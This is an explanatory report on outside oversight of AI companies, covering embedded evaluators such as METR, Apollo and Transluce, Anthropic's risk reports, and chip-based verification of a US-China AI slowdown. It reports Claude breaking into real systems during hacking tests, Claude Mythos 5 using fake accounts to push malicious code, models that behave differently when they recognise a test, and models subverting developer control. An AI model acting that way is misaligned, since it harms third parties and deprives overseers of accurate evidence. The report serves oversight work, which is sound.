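Outsiders' requests for records can expose gaps in a company's own investigation, even when nobody is trying to mislead. In July 2026 Anthropic searched about 141,000 transcripts of hacking tests and found three incidents in which Claude had broken into real systems. The testers had told Claude that it was in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected it. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that the search missed a set of transcripts, and that the company discovered a fourth incident only in August, while assembling transcripts that METR, an outside organization, had requested.

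Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. A first scan flagged 9.2 million, which Claude then reviewed. A person reading one a minute would need about 77 working years to review the flagged transcripts. Outsiders therefore have to let AI do most of the reading, and if they use the company's own model, they must trust it to report misconduct by other versions of itself.

It is even harder to establish that a company isn't secretly using a stronger model. METR tried a partial solution in early 2026, when several companies gave it access to their most capable internal models, including the raw chains of thought. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) assesses whole companies instead of single models, and METR plans to repeat the exercise periodically, regardless of release schedules. But a company could still hold back its best model. An evaluator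 with the computing records might notice a large training run that doesn't correspond to any listed model. By Kaplan's figures, a frontier model may now take a smaller run than it used to, which would make this check less reliable.

### Why tests of finished models are not enough

Outside testing was once limited to trying a model shortly before its release. OpenAI has given outside laboratories early versions of its models since GPT-4. For GPT-5, it arranged tests of hacking, deception, planning for laboratory work and the ability to act alone for long periods.

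Apollo Research, which tests whether models scheme against their developers, gives three reasons why testing only the finished model is insufficient in *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026). First, a misaligned model could do serious damage inside the company long before release, for instance by corrupting its successor's training. Second, many risks depend on the company's procedures, such as whether its monitors cover every internal use, and nobody can learn about those by questioning the model. Third, models increasingly detect when they are being tested. Apollo adds that no test of a finished model could have caught the Hugging Face break-in, which happened much earlier in development.

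### What an embedded evaluator does

An embedded evaluator works inside the company for weeks or months. The company and the evaluator first agree on which claims to check and which models and records are relevant. The company vets the evaluator's staff and gives them company computers and a place to work, so that sensitive files stay on its premises. The staff then read internal records, run their own tests and question employees. They write a report, the company asks them to redact confidential information, and they publish the rest.

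Amodei compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors whom regulators place inside banks, but those supervisors have legal powers that the evaluators lack. A bank cannot choose its supervisors, deny them records or make them leave, and their agency can order it to change its practices. Supervisors keep most of their findings confidential, which matters less because their agency can act on them. Evaluators cannot order a company to do anything, so publication is almost their only means of influence, and the terms on which they can publish are as important as their access.

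#### Anthropic and METR

On 15 October 2026, about a month after Amodei's promise, Anthropic announced that it had started giving a METR team access similar to an employee's. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that six people had received company equipment and workspace. They have almost the same access to internal tools and systems as Anthropic's own risk assessment team, according to *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず* (春夏冬, 2026).

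Boero (2026) emphasises in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* that METR may publish its conclusions without giving Anthropic a veto. Anthropic can still require redactions of some sensitive material. In *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), Anthropic says that some of its safety information would help malicious people or competitors, so it wants evaluators to see that information and give the public their reasoned conclusions. It wants evaluators who are expert at testing frontier models and hold no shares in the company they assess. Irene Solaiman, the policy chief of Hugging Face, said that evaluators need expertise and repeatable tests as well as access. Anthropic was in early discussions with Hugging Face about a similar role.

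#### OpenAI's first phase

On 16 November OpenAI announced agreements with four organisations, in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. They have different assignments:

- Apollo Research will examine whether models try to subvert their developers' control. Its six staff will spend four months checking four claims: that training did not reward subversion, that hard tests do not bring it out, that models have not attempted it during internal use, and that monitors could detect the reasoning behind it.
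- METR will look for misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run so far, including failures that OpenAI's own monitors may have missed. A separate assessment of the monitors is planned but not final.
- Transluce, a nonprofit research laboratory, will spend six weeks, starting in early December, reviewing OpenAI's own alignment tests.
- Goodfire, which studies the internal workings of models, will help monitor and debug training runs, mainly for OpenAI's researchers.

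These are useful questions, and some concern models the public has never seen. But none of the four assignments covers the speed of development. If OpenAI promised to delay its next training run, none of these evaluators would be responsible for confirming that it had.

Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* sets out the terms in most detail. Transluce's staff will see a handful of models, including at least one that OpenAI uses only internally, along with raw chains of thought, many transcripts and the company's safety documents. They may ask for more, and OpenAI will decide whether to provide it. Transluce will publish its requests and any refusals. Disputes go to OpenAI's executives and then to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, which Transluce can also approach directly.

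Transluce controls the text of its report, but OpenAI can ask it to remove confidential information. Transluce is also not allowed to publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. Only the board committee will receive the full findings. The ban on publishing results about internal models removes much of the point of embedding, because the public could have learned about released models in other ways. If Transluce found that an internal model was deceiving its developers, the public might not hear about it until OpenAI released the model, if it ever did.

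Apollo can cite employees' statements as evidence only if OpenAI formally confirms them or Apollo can independently establish the facts. If OpenAI declines to confirm a statement, Apollo may say so. OpenAI cannot ask for redactions merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) calls the right to explain such limits an essential part of the agreement. OpenAI's rules also cover conflicts of interest and "cool off periods", which presumably keep an assessor from moving straight into a job at the company. That would partly address Karpf's worry about evaluators who hope to work for the firms they judge.

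In September Altman had promised outsiders "employee-like access", but Transluce says its own access is not comparable. Sydney Von Arx, the founder of the research group Nightingale, told NPR in *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that only two of the four assessors seemed really able to talk to employees, and that none could read Slack, where staff discuss their work. If an employee whom OpenAI has not approved in advance contacts Apollo, Apollo must involve OpenAI before discussing anything substantial. OpenAI replied that no standards for embedded assessment exist yet, that assessors can ask to speak to more people, and that it expects to deepen the arrangement.

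Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the choice of evaluators but thinks OpenAI has retreated from Altman's promise. OpenAI presented the programme as fulfilling the White House Accord, which asked for less. A company can reasonably begin with a narrow pilot. The broader assessment that Transluce and OpenAI intend to start early in 2027 will be the test, since its details are still open.

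### Safety cases for training

Evaluators work faster if the company has already written down why it thinks its work is safe. In September OpenAI argued that developers should have to produce structured safety documents before they continue any frontier reinforcement learning run. Ideally these would be safety cases like those aircraft makers and nuclear operators prepare. Google DeepMind already requires safety cases at its critical capability levels, but OpenAI's outline covers training, when the model is still changing.

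The outline covers technical safeguards, rules for how staff run the training, and investigations of any misaligned behaviour. OpenAI calls full safety cases an "aspirational north star", because each new level of ability brings behaviour that is hard to foresee.

If a company claims that agents in training cannot reach the internet, an evaluator can inspect the network settings, try to connect, and search old transcripts for web addresses. Anthropic's faulty hacking tests would have failed such a check. The claim that a model has no hidden goals is much harder to test. Apollo's assignment at OpenAI breaks it into four narrower claims, each requiring particular records or experiments. A written case also makes it harder for a company to change its reasons afterwards, because an evaluator can compare the original argument with what happened.

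But a document that looks complete can still omit the most important danger. OpenAI would have written its safety case for the July test before anyone imagined 1,200 agents sharing a message board. Evaluators should be free to investigate risks that the company didn't list, as METR can within the agreed part of OpenAI's training run.

### METR's October review

METR's two assessments of Anthropic in the autumn of 2026 show how much difference access makes. The October one, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), was based only on the internal version of a report that Anthropic had written in August. The reviewers had agreed to this limit before the new access began, and they called the review relatively lightweight. Anthropic could have vetoed the review or redacted any part of it but did neither, and METR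 made only minor changes in response to Anthropic's comments.

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) argues that the company's models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, meaning the ability to do serious harm unnoticed. It also argues that the misalignment Anthropic knows about should cause little harm, and that severe misalignment it doesn't know about is very unlikely. If something does go wrong, the report argues, monitoring and other safeguards will probably limit most kinds of damage.

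Jurkovic and colleagues agreed, as their best guess, that the risk of catastrophe from misaligned models was low as of July. They based this mainly on the models' limited abilities, and much less on the safeguards or alignment training. They found Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment", and they weren't confident that the company's methods would detect a higher risk if there were one. Examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version made them think its monitoring was weaker than outsiders would suppose.

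This result is worse for Anthropic than "low risk" suggests. Limited ability is a good reason to consider a model safe today, but that reason weakens with each more capable model. The safety argument would then have to depend on monitoring and alignment, the parts of it that METR doubted.

In May, METR (2026) had reached a similarly split verdict on Anthropic's February report, which argued that AI automating research posed very little risk. METR agreed with the conclusion, partly because of evidence that had appeared since the model's release, but judged the report's own evidence inadequate. It criticised a staff survey for its small sample and crude questions, and noticed that Anthropic had counted a missing answer as a "no". It also objected that Anthropic had overlooked the possibility that AI could speed up research substantially before fully automating it, and by November such a speed-up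 seemed to have happened.

### METR's November assessment

The November assessment examined the company much more closely. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR spent just over eleven weeks inside Anthropic, ending on 29 October, with the equivalent of roughly two and a half full-time employees. METR held about fifteen interviews and studied internal data on benchmark results, training compute, staff numbers and the use of AI. It took no payment, but Anthropic gave it free use of its models, mostly to analyse the data.

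METR estimated that Anthropic's progress on well-specified tasks had roughly doubled in speed compared with the period from March 2024 to October 2025. The public evidence comes mainly from Anthropic's capabilities index, where scores have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95 per cent interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other ways of analysing the data give between 1.1 and 2.9, and including every developer's models lowers the figure to 1.4. METR offers two explanations for that lower figure. Anthropic's earlier scores may be too low, which would make the later rise look too steep, or its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than its rivals' models, which would make the comparison misleading.

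METR's overall range was wide, from about 1.3 to 3. Its staff were apparently not unanimous, since *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) attributes the main judgement to most of those who worked on the assessment.

The result still depended on access. Mowshowitz points out that someone who saw only released models could argue that progress had jumped once, with Claude Mythos, and otherwise continued at its old pace. The scores of unreleased models rule out that explanation.

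#### How much of the speed comes from AI

METR guessed that AI caused about 80 per cent of the current acceleration, while Tadepalli puts the share below half. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) tried to work out what METR's view would imply. She works at METR but did not take part in the assessment or see the redacted evidence.

Cotra reasons that a model's ability depends on better methods as well as on training compute. If compute keeps growing at its old rate, methods have to improve two to three times as fast for overall progress to double. Finding better methods takes researchers' labour and compute for experiments. If the two matter equally, progress in methods is proportional to labour^0.5 × compute^0.5, so researchers would have to accomplish four to nine times (2² to 3²) as much work with the same compute. She raises this to perhaps ten because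 easy discoveries run out sooner when research goes faster. Anthropic's staff informally report a gain of about twelve times.

That agreement is weaker than it looks. METR had warned in May that people answer such surveys unreliably. And if Anthropic also gave its researchers more compute for experiments, as Tadepalli argues, they would have needed a smaller gain from AI. Anthropic's internal records might settle the dispute, but Anthropic's redactions include METR's reasons for its 80 per cent estimate.

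#### The threshold

The assessment bore directly on a promise in Anthropic's policy, which sets a threshold for automated research. Anthropic crosses it if progress reaches twice its earlier speed and AI is plausibly the cause. In August Anthropic told the public that AI was speeding up its research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Brinsa reports that the private version was less definite. Its central estimate was just below two. Anthropic thought this was more likely too high than too low, but also wrote that a factor above two seemed plausible.

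METR calculated from figures in the private version that one leading indicator implied a factor of 1.97. It suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two". METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published on the same day as the assessment, agreed that the catastrophic risk from the mid-July models was low, but said the models had plausibly already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. That week, Anthropic said in a filing for its share sale that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. Cotra reads METR's assessment as showing that the company had already crossed it.

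Anthropic's public sentence may have been true, but a reader would probably have concluded that the company was further from its threshold than it was. Only someone able to compare the two versions could have noticed this.

### Where embedded evaluation can fail

#### Who chooses the evaluator

METR and Transluce avoid the most obvious conflict of interest by refusing payment. But Anthropic and OpenAI still choose their evaluators, decide how much access to give them, and could end the arrangement. Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that METR is not a meaningful check, because it has too few staff, no authority that Anthropic can't revoke, and too many personal connections to the people it assesses. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a research centre that also hosts some of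 those employees. Gyges argues that the rules for financial auditors would probably disqualify METR.

METR's ties to Anthropic have not stopped it from criticising the company, but the complaints about its staff and authority are still valid. The November assessment took about 28 working weeks in total, which is very little for a company of Anthropic's size. An evaluator that depends on a company's goodwill also has a reason to hold back criticism, even if it never does.

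It would be acceptable for the industry to pay evaluators if companies couldn't control the payment. American banks pay fees that fund one of their main regulators, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, but a bank that dislikes its examiner cannot hire another. A regulator could likewise assign AI evaluators and charge the company a fee. Amodei's proposed law would require companies to admit evaluators, which would address evaluators' risk of losing access, but companies might still be able to choose the evaluators they liked best.

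#### What the evaluator may publish

Anthropic's redactions removed most of METR's strongest evidence from the November assessment. Anthropic said they were "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". This is a serious reason, since publishing a faster way to do AI research would work against pacing. METR could state its main conclusions about risk freely, and it published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss.

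Readers therefore know that something is missing, but must trust METR about what the missing material implies. That material includes the analysis of possible bottlenecks, which is relevant to whether progress will keep accelerating. A second evaluator or a government agency could read the full version and say whether it agrees with METR, without making the details public. Mowshowitz supports the journalist Kelsey Piper's more forceful suggestion that Congress subpoena Anthropic for what it knows.

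#### Models that know they are being tested

Outsiders who test a company's model may not see how it ordinarily behaves, because it may recognise the test. During a test by the UK's AI Security Institute, Claude Mythos 5 used fake accounts to press a real software developer to approve malicious code. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that the institute and Anthropic both found Mythos 5 the most aggressive model they had tested. They disagreed about whether newer models behaved better because of improved training or because they more often recognised a test.

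These explanations have opposite implications, and more tests of the same kind cannot show which is right. Evaluators can learn more from records of real work, where a model has less reason to suspect a test. Apollo's examination of internal use at OpenAI may therefore be more valuable than another set of simulations. Comparing versions of a model from different stages of training can also help, because it may show whether good behaviour and the ability to recognise tests appeared together. Neither method would be conclusive for a model capable enough to treat all its work as a possible test.

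#### Employees who fear for their jobs

Evaluators also need employees to tell them where to look. On 9 October 2026 OpenAI announced that it had dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for a "breach of trust". The company said that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out" and that an investigation had found that the researchers broke its rules on handling sensitive information, according to the Associated Press in *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026).

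The three dispute this and accuse OpenAI of putting its own interests before safety. Korbak said the company had told him that the problem was how he had communicated with METR, and that talking to METR was his job. In a letter, the three wrote that they feared OpenAI's messages about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement about safety.

Outsiders cannot tell which account is right without knowing what the researchers shared and what the rules allowed them to share. Both accounts could be partly true, since an employee whose job is to inform an evaluator can break a confidentiality rule that doesn't specify what the evaluator may know. Whatever the reason for the dismissals, colleagues who heard Korbak's account would hesitate to volunteer information to METR.

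The pilot that OpenAI announced five weeks later has clearer rules, but they offer little to a worried employee. Staff on the approved list can talk to assessors, but if anyone else approaches Apollo with a serious concern, OpenAI learns who they are before they can discuss it properly. Mowshowitz reports that former OpenAI safety researchers found the pilot's conditions unacceptable. A better rule would let any employee speak to an embedded evaluator in confidence and make the evaluator responsible for keeping trade secrets out of the published report.

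## How could a slowdown be verified between rival countries?

Embedded evaluators can work inside a company only with its permission. China is unlikely to trust evaluators chosen by OpenAI, and the United States would not take a Chinese laboratory's word that it had slowed down. The hotline between the two governments lets them discuss an accident, but it doesn't let either see how the other is using its data centres. Most proposals for verifying a slowdown start with AI chips.

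### Why chips come first

*Verifying International Agreements on AI*, a RAND working paper by Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), considers what an inspector could track. AI chips are easier to track than algorithms, data or electricity because they are specialised physical objects and a frontier model needs thousands of them for months. Algorithms and data take up very little space, and electricity has many other uses.

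Few companies make advanced AI chips. Scher and colleagues, who drafted a proposed US-China agreement to halt progress towards superintelligence, note that Nvidia designs the vast majority of AI chips and that Taiwan's TSMC makes about 90 per cent of the most advanced processors in them. Two or three companies dominate production of the specialised memory the chips use, and only the Dutch firm ASML makes the most advanced lithography machines, which print the circuits. China is building its own supply chain, so inspectors would have to monitor Chinese factories too.

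Large data centres are hard to hide because of their size and the power they draw. In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025), Scher and colleagues measure them in H100s, an Nvidia chip used as a standard unit. They think a site with 100,000 H100s is easy to find and one with 10,000 probably is too. They are unsure about sites with 1,000, and those with fewer than 100 may be quite difficult to find. The paper therefore recommends tracking the chips themselves instead of relying on finding rogue data centres.

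Finding the chips is only part of the job. Baker and colleagues divide verification into four questions:

1. Did the declared chips do the work their owner says they did?
2. Did that work comply with the rules?
3. Did the declared chips also do work that nobody declared?
4. Does anyone have a large undeclared cluster of chips?

A country that wanted to cheat would choose the violation least likely to be detected. Suppose inspectors would catch 95 per cent of violations at declared sites but only 30 per cent of secret data centres. The country would build a secret data centre, and its chance of being caught would be about 30 per cent, however good the checks at declared sites were.

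### What each check can detect

| Check | What it can detect | What it misses | Does it exist? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip registers and tracking from the factory | Missing or smuggled chips | Chips sold before tracking began; what a chip is computing | Export controls and a voluntary location service do, but no international register |
| Inspection of data centres | Undeclared chips or cables at a known site | Unknown sites; most of what the software is doing | Routine at nuclear plants, but not between countries for AI |
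| Devices attached to the chips | Work that doesn't match the owner's declaration | Jobs small enough to hide in the margin of error | Mostly still research |
| Security features inside the chips | Which software and models ran | Tampering by the owner or manufacturer; older chips | Partly, but probably not secure enough |
| Intelligence gathering | Secret sites, purchases and plans | Small projects; findings too secret to share | Yes |
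| Whistleblowers and interviews | Any violation that staff know about | Small projects with loyal staff | Yes within some countries, but no international programme for AI |

#### Tracking where chips are

Location tracking is the closest of these to becoming law. The Chip Security Act, a US bill, would require exported AI chips to have some mechanism for detecting smuggling to China. One option is a "ping", in which a server sends the chip a message, the chip signs its reply with a secret key, and the server measures the delay. Signals travel through optical fibre at about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so if the round trip takes 10 milliseconds, the chip is at most about 1,000 kilometres away. The owner can't speed up the reply, and as an opinion piece in the Washington Examiner points out, delaying it only enlarges the area where the chip might be, which would itself look suspicious.

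The Semiconductor Industry Association called the bill's requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Bill Foster, a congressman who co-sponsors the bill and once designed chips, says Nvidia's representatives privately told him the company could meet them (Newsroom America, *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts*, 2026). Independent experts told Reuters that much of the technology was already in Nvidia's chips. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund, which campaigns for the bill, says working prototypes run on H100s. The claim that tracking is infeasible therefore looks weak, although nobody has tested tracking on millions of chips whose owners are trying to defeat it.

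The bill's wording may be a bigger problem. Rehman (2026), a self-described non-expert, notes in the blog post *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* that "periodic" audits would satisfy the version that a House committee passed in March. An owner who knows when the auditors are coming can move the chips first. The bill would also give the government up to a year to impose the requirement.

In early December, Congress was still negotiating the annual defence bill, which may include the act. Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026) reported that on 3 December the chair of the Senate Banking Committee backed a group of bills restricting chip sales to China. Even if the act passes, it will be an export control rather than a mutual check, because it would give China no information about American chips.

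#### Checking what chips compute

To check a declared job, inspectors could rerun randomly chosen parts of it on a small computer cluster that both countries have secured. If the owner has described the job honestly, the results should match. Power meters would help inspectors estimate the total work done by the site's chips. If the declared jobs accounted for only 80 per cent of that total, the owner would have to explain the rest. Inspectors could also use devices called network taps to record the data passing between chips and compare it with the declaration.

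Inspectors could add some of these devices to existing chips, which makes those devices attractive for an early agreement. But Baker and colleagues list several unsolved problems, such as detecting data designed to make a false declaration look correct.

Features inside the chips could reveal more. "Secure boot" lets a chip start only with approved system software, which could then keep a signed record of what the chip did. "Confidential computing" lets an inspector test a model without the inspector seeing the model or the owner seeing the test. The UK's AI Security Institute has piloted this with Anthropic and OpenMined, a nonprofit that works on privacy technology. But Baker and colleagues expect that skilled attackers could break into current versions. A government would also have to trust chips designed by its rival's companies, and it might reasonably fear a hidden back door. *Mechanisms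 to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* adds that it may be very difficult to build checks that a highly capable AI system couldn't defeat.

#### Relying on people

Whistleblower programmes and interviews need no new technology, so countries could start them soonest. They work best against large projects. If each person who knows about a violation has a 1 per cent chance of reporting it, independently of the others, a project with 300 such people has a 95 per cent chance of exposure. With 20 people, the chance is 18 per cent. A state can lower both figures by choosing loyal staff and threatening their families, so Scher and colleagues propose offering asylum to whistleblowers and their relatives.

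### The draft agreement between the United States and China

Scher and colleagues' draft agreement combines nearly all these checks. They admit that neither government currently wants such an agreement, and suggest building up to it in stages, starting with transparency. The draft specifies who would check what, which makes it useful even to people who would rather pace AI development than halt it.

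The draft bans training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP and requires monitoring of those between 10²² and 10²⁴. For a monitored run, the developer must report the plan in advance and give the coalition's technical staff supervised access to all the code and data. American and Chinese inspectors must be at the site, and inspectors from either country can refuse permission. Runs below 10²² FLOP need no approval. A separate limit of 10²³ FLOP applies to further training of models that existed before the agreement. By mid-2025, between 50 and 100 models had already been trained with more than 10²⁴ FLOP, and anyone could download many of them, so the draft forbids large improvements to these models but not their use.

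Any cluster with more computing power than 16 H100s must be in a declared facility. Each country has 120 days to submit a register of these clusters, with serial numbers where available, and must update it at least every 90 days. It must give 14 days' notice before moving AI chips. Broken chips count as working ones until inspectors certify their destruction. Inspectors also track new chips from the factory onwards, and any factory where they can't track the chips must stop making them.

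Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so the rule would affect few individuals. At an optimistic but realistic speed, they would take about a week to reach 10²² FLOP and two years to reach 10²⁴. Someone with the largest cluster allowed without declaration could therefore skip getting permission for a run large enough to require monitoring, but a banned run would be impractically slow.

If inspectors can't establish what a declared cluster is doing, its owner must switch it off. The scheme can therefore be used before the verification technology is mature, because any uncertainty counts against the owner. The rule also gives companies a strong reason to help develop better checks.

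#### Limits on research

The draft also restricts research that would make general-purpose models much more capable or much cheaper to train, help developers spread training over unmonitored sites, or produce better AI chips. A technical body would decide which of this research to ban and which to monitor. Work on particular applications, such as medical diagnosis, would remain unrestricted.

Each country would create an agency that keeps in touch with researchers and punishes violations. American and Chinese auditors would work inside high-risk organisations and interview people who used to do restricted research. Scher and colleagues estimate that the leading AI companies have about 5,000 technical staff, of whom perhaps a few hundred are critical to frontier work. Intelligence services could plausibly track a few hundred people, but far more people know enough to do useful research.

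#### Who can order an inspection?

A country that suspects a violation could request a "challenge inspection", and the suspected country would have to open the site within 24 hours of approval. But every member of an Executive Council would have to approve the request. The council would at first consist of the United States and China, so either could block an inspection of its own sites.

If a country refused an inspection, the other side could treat the refusal as a sign of guilt, as happens in nuclear non-proliferation. But refusing would also give a cheating country more time, and an innocent government might refuse in order to protect military secrets. A better rule would give each country a fixed number of inspections a year that the other could not refuse.

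### What better algorithms do to a fixed limit

Suppose a treaty bans training runs above 10²⁶ FLOP, the figure in California's law. A chip such as the H100 delivers about 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second. The largest legal run therefore takes

10²⁶ ÷ (4 × 10¹⁴) = 2.5 × 10¹¹ chip-seconds.

A training run of about 2.9 million chip-days would take 29,000 chips 100 days. If each chip needs 1.4 kilowatts, including cooling, the site would draw about 40 megawatts, and intelligence services could probably find it.

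Now suppose algorithms become six times as efficient in a year. The same result needs only 1.7 × 10²⁵ FLOP, or about 4,800 chips for 100 days, and the site draws about 7 megawatts, no more than many factories. The number of chips continues to fall:

| Years later | Chips needed if efficiency triples each year | Chips needed if it rises sixfold each year |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 29,000 | 29,000 |
| 1 | 9,600 | 4,800 |
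| 2 | 3,200 | 800 |
| 3 | 1,100 | 130 |

Scher and colleagues use the slower rate, which comes from earlier research on language models. They warn that progress can also come in jumps. By one estimate, the transformer design behind today's language models cut the computing power needed by a factor of about seven on its own. By Kaplan's figures, a limit of 10²⁶ FLOP would already be too high.

A fixed limit weakens over time. After one year, a developer that obeys it can train a model that would previously have taken 6 × 10²⁶ FLOP, and one that wants to hide a model of the original strength needs only a sixth as many chips. Governments can stop compliant developers from training stronger models by lowering the limit sixfold each year, which would take it from 10²⁶ to below 10²⁴ FLOP in less than three years. But lowering the limit doesn't make small sites easier to find, and it brings many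 more people and companies under inspection.

The draft agreement faces the second problem from its first day. A run of 10²⁴ FLOP needs only about 290 chips for 100 days, and Scher and colleagues are unsure whether intelligence services could find even a site with 1,000, so the agreement has to rely mainly on registers, sales records and informants. The exemption for 16 chips would also permit more capable training over time. After one year of sixfold progress, those chips could do in about four months what takes them two years today. This is the best argument for restricting research, because the chip limits would soon fail otherwise.

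Baker and colleagues, by contrast, doubt that any agreement can indefinitely prevent people from reaching a given level of AI capability. They think verification should focus on the frontier, so that governments understand new abilities and can prepare defences before those abilities spread. Slower chip production could give them more time to do so. This focus on preparation is more realistic, and it suits a slowdown of a year or two much better than a halt lasting decades.

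### The hard cases

#### Reinforcement learning spread over many sites

Ordinary training requires chips to exchange data very quickly, while answering users' questions does not. Inspectors could therefore require slow cables between chips, which would let a data centre run existing models but prevent it from training new ones. Reinforcement learning weakens this method because much of it consists of a model attempting tasks, which looks like ordinary use. Many sites could run these attempts and send the results to one site, which would update the model and send out new copies.

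A model with a trillion parameters, stored at one byte each, takes up a terabyte. A one-gigabit-per-second connection could deliver it in just over two hours, so each site could receive several updates a day. The draft agreement treats chips at different sites as one cluster if they work on the same job, so a large unapproved run split across sites would be illegal, but inspectors would still have to detect it. They could look for regular deliveries of very large files, or regenerate a sample of a site's past answers with the declared model. If the answers didn't match, the owner might have secretly changed the model.

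#### Secret stockpiles

A register can be almost complete and still miss enough chips to matter. Suppose a country has the equivalent of two million H100s and declares 99 per cent of them. The missing 20,000 could complete the 10²⁶ FLOP run in about 145 days, or in 24 days after a year of sixfold progress. Scher and colleagues stress that the danger depends on the number of unmonitored chips, not on their share of the total. Tracking only new chips would leave out the existing stock.

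Inspectors could compare the register with manufacturers' sales records and investigate any gap. This should work fairly well for chips from TSMC, but less well for chips that a government secretly made at home. Large secret state facilities probably didn't exist when Scher and colleagues wrote in 2025, but they expected that to change as governments recognised AI's strategic importance. This is a reason to start a register soon, even if the countries haven't agreed on any limits.

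#### Research that needs few chips

A few researchers with ordinary computers could develop a new training method or a different approach to AI, and a chip register would not reveal their work. Interviews and informants might, but they are less likely to do so when the group is smaller.

AI has made research harder to monitor. The draft's monitoring plan relies on there being few people who can do the research, and Scher and colleagues wrote that the AI models of August 2025 did not obviously seem able to advance the field much themselves. By October 2026, METR thought AI was responsible for most of the acceleration in Anthropic's research. Inspectors would therefore also have to check how existing models were being used, which Scher and colleagues consider much harder than detecting the training of a new one.

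#### Inspections that expose secrets

An American company would be reluctant to show its training code to Chinese inspectors, who might learn how to build better models. Baker and colleagues propose keeping the code and the model on secure computers that run agreed tests and release very little information, such as "pass" or "fail". The draft agreement forbids inspectors from taking away data or storage devices, but they can remember what they read, so secure computers would protect the company better.

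Military data centres are harder to verify. Scher and colleagues would allow more automated checks and fewer foreign inspectors at sensitive sites. Governments would probably insist on this exception, but it would also give them an obvious place to hide a forbidden training run. The countries might agree to keep AI chips out of such sites as far as possible, so that fewer sites needed the exception.

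### How far does the comparison with nuclear weapons go?

Distrust alone doesn't rule out verification, since rivals have accepted very intrusive checks before. The United States and the Soviet Union agreed in 1987 to let inspectors watch the gates of former missile factories, weigh vehicles as they left and sometimes x-ray them. Verification of the 1991 START treaty involved hundreds of inspections in the first few years. The International Atomic Energy Agency uses more than 1,400 cameras and 23,000 seals to monitor nuclear material and equipment worldwide.

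Counting chips reveals much less than counting missiles, because a chip that serves customers in the morning can train a forbidden model in the afternoon. The computing needed to train a model of a given capability also falls sixfold every year, while the material needed for a bomb does not. And a country that steals a trained model can copy it at almost no cost, whereas one that steals a bomb design still needs uranium or plutonium.

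The two kinds of agreement can also tolerate different amounts of cheating. The Non-Proliferation Treaty probably limited the number of nuclear states, even though India, Pakistan, Israel and North Korea acquired weapons. Scher and colleagues argue that an agreement on superintelligence can't tolerate a single failure. An agreement on pacing could still work despite small violations, provided each country detected the other's violations before they led to a decisive lead.

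The 1963 test ban is probably the most useful precedent for slowing AI development. It covered the nuclear tests that countries could verify and left out underground tests because they were hard to detect. A first AI agreement could cover training at large declared sites and leave out small clusters. But its negotiators would have to expect that training they can detect now may become undetectable within three years, a problem the 1963 negotiators did not have. The agreement would therefore need a way to change its limits much faster than countries usually amend a treaty.
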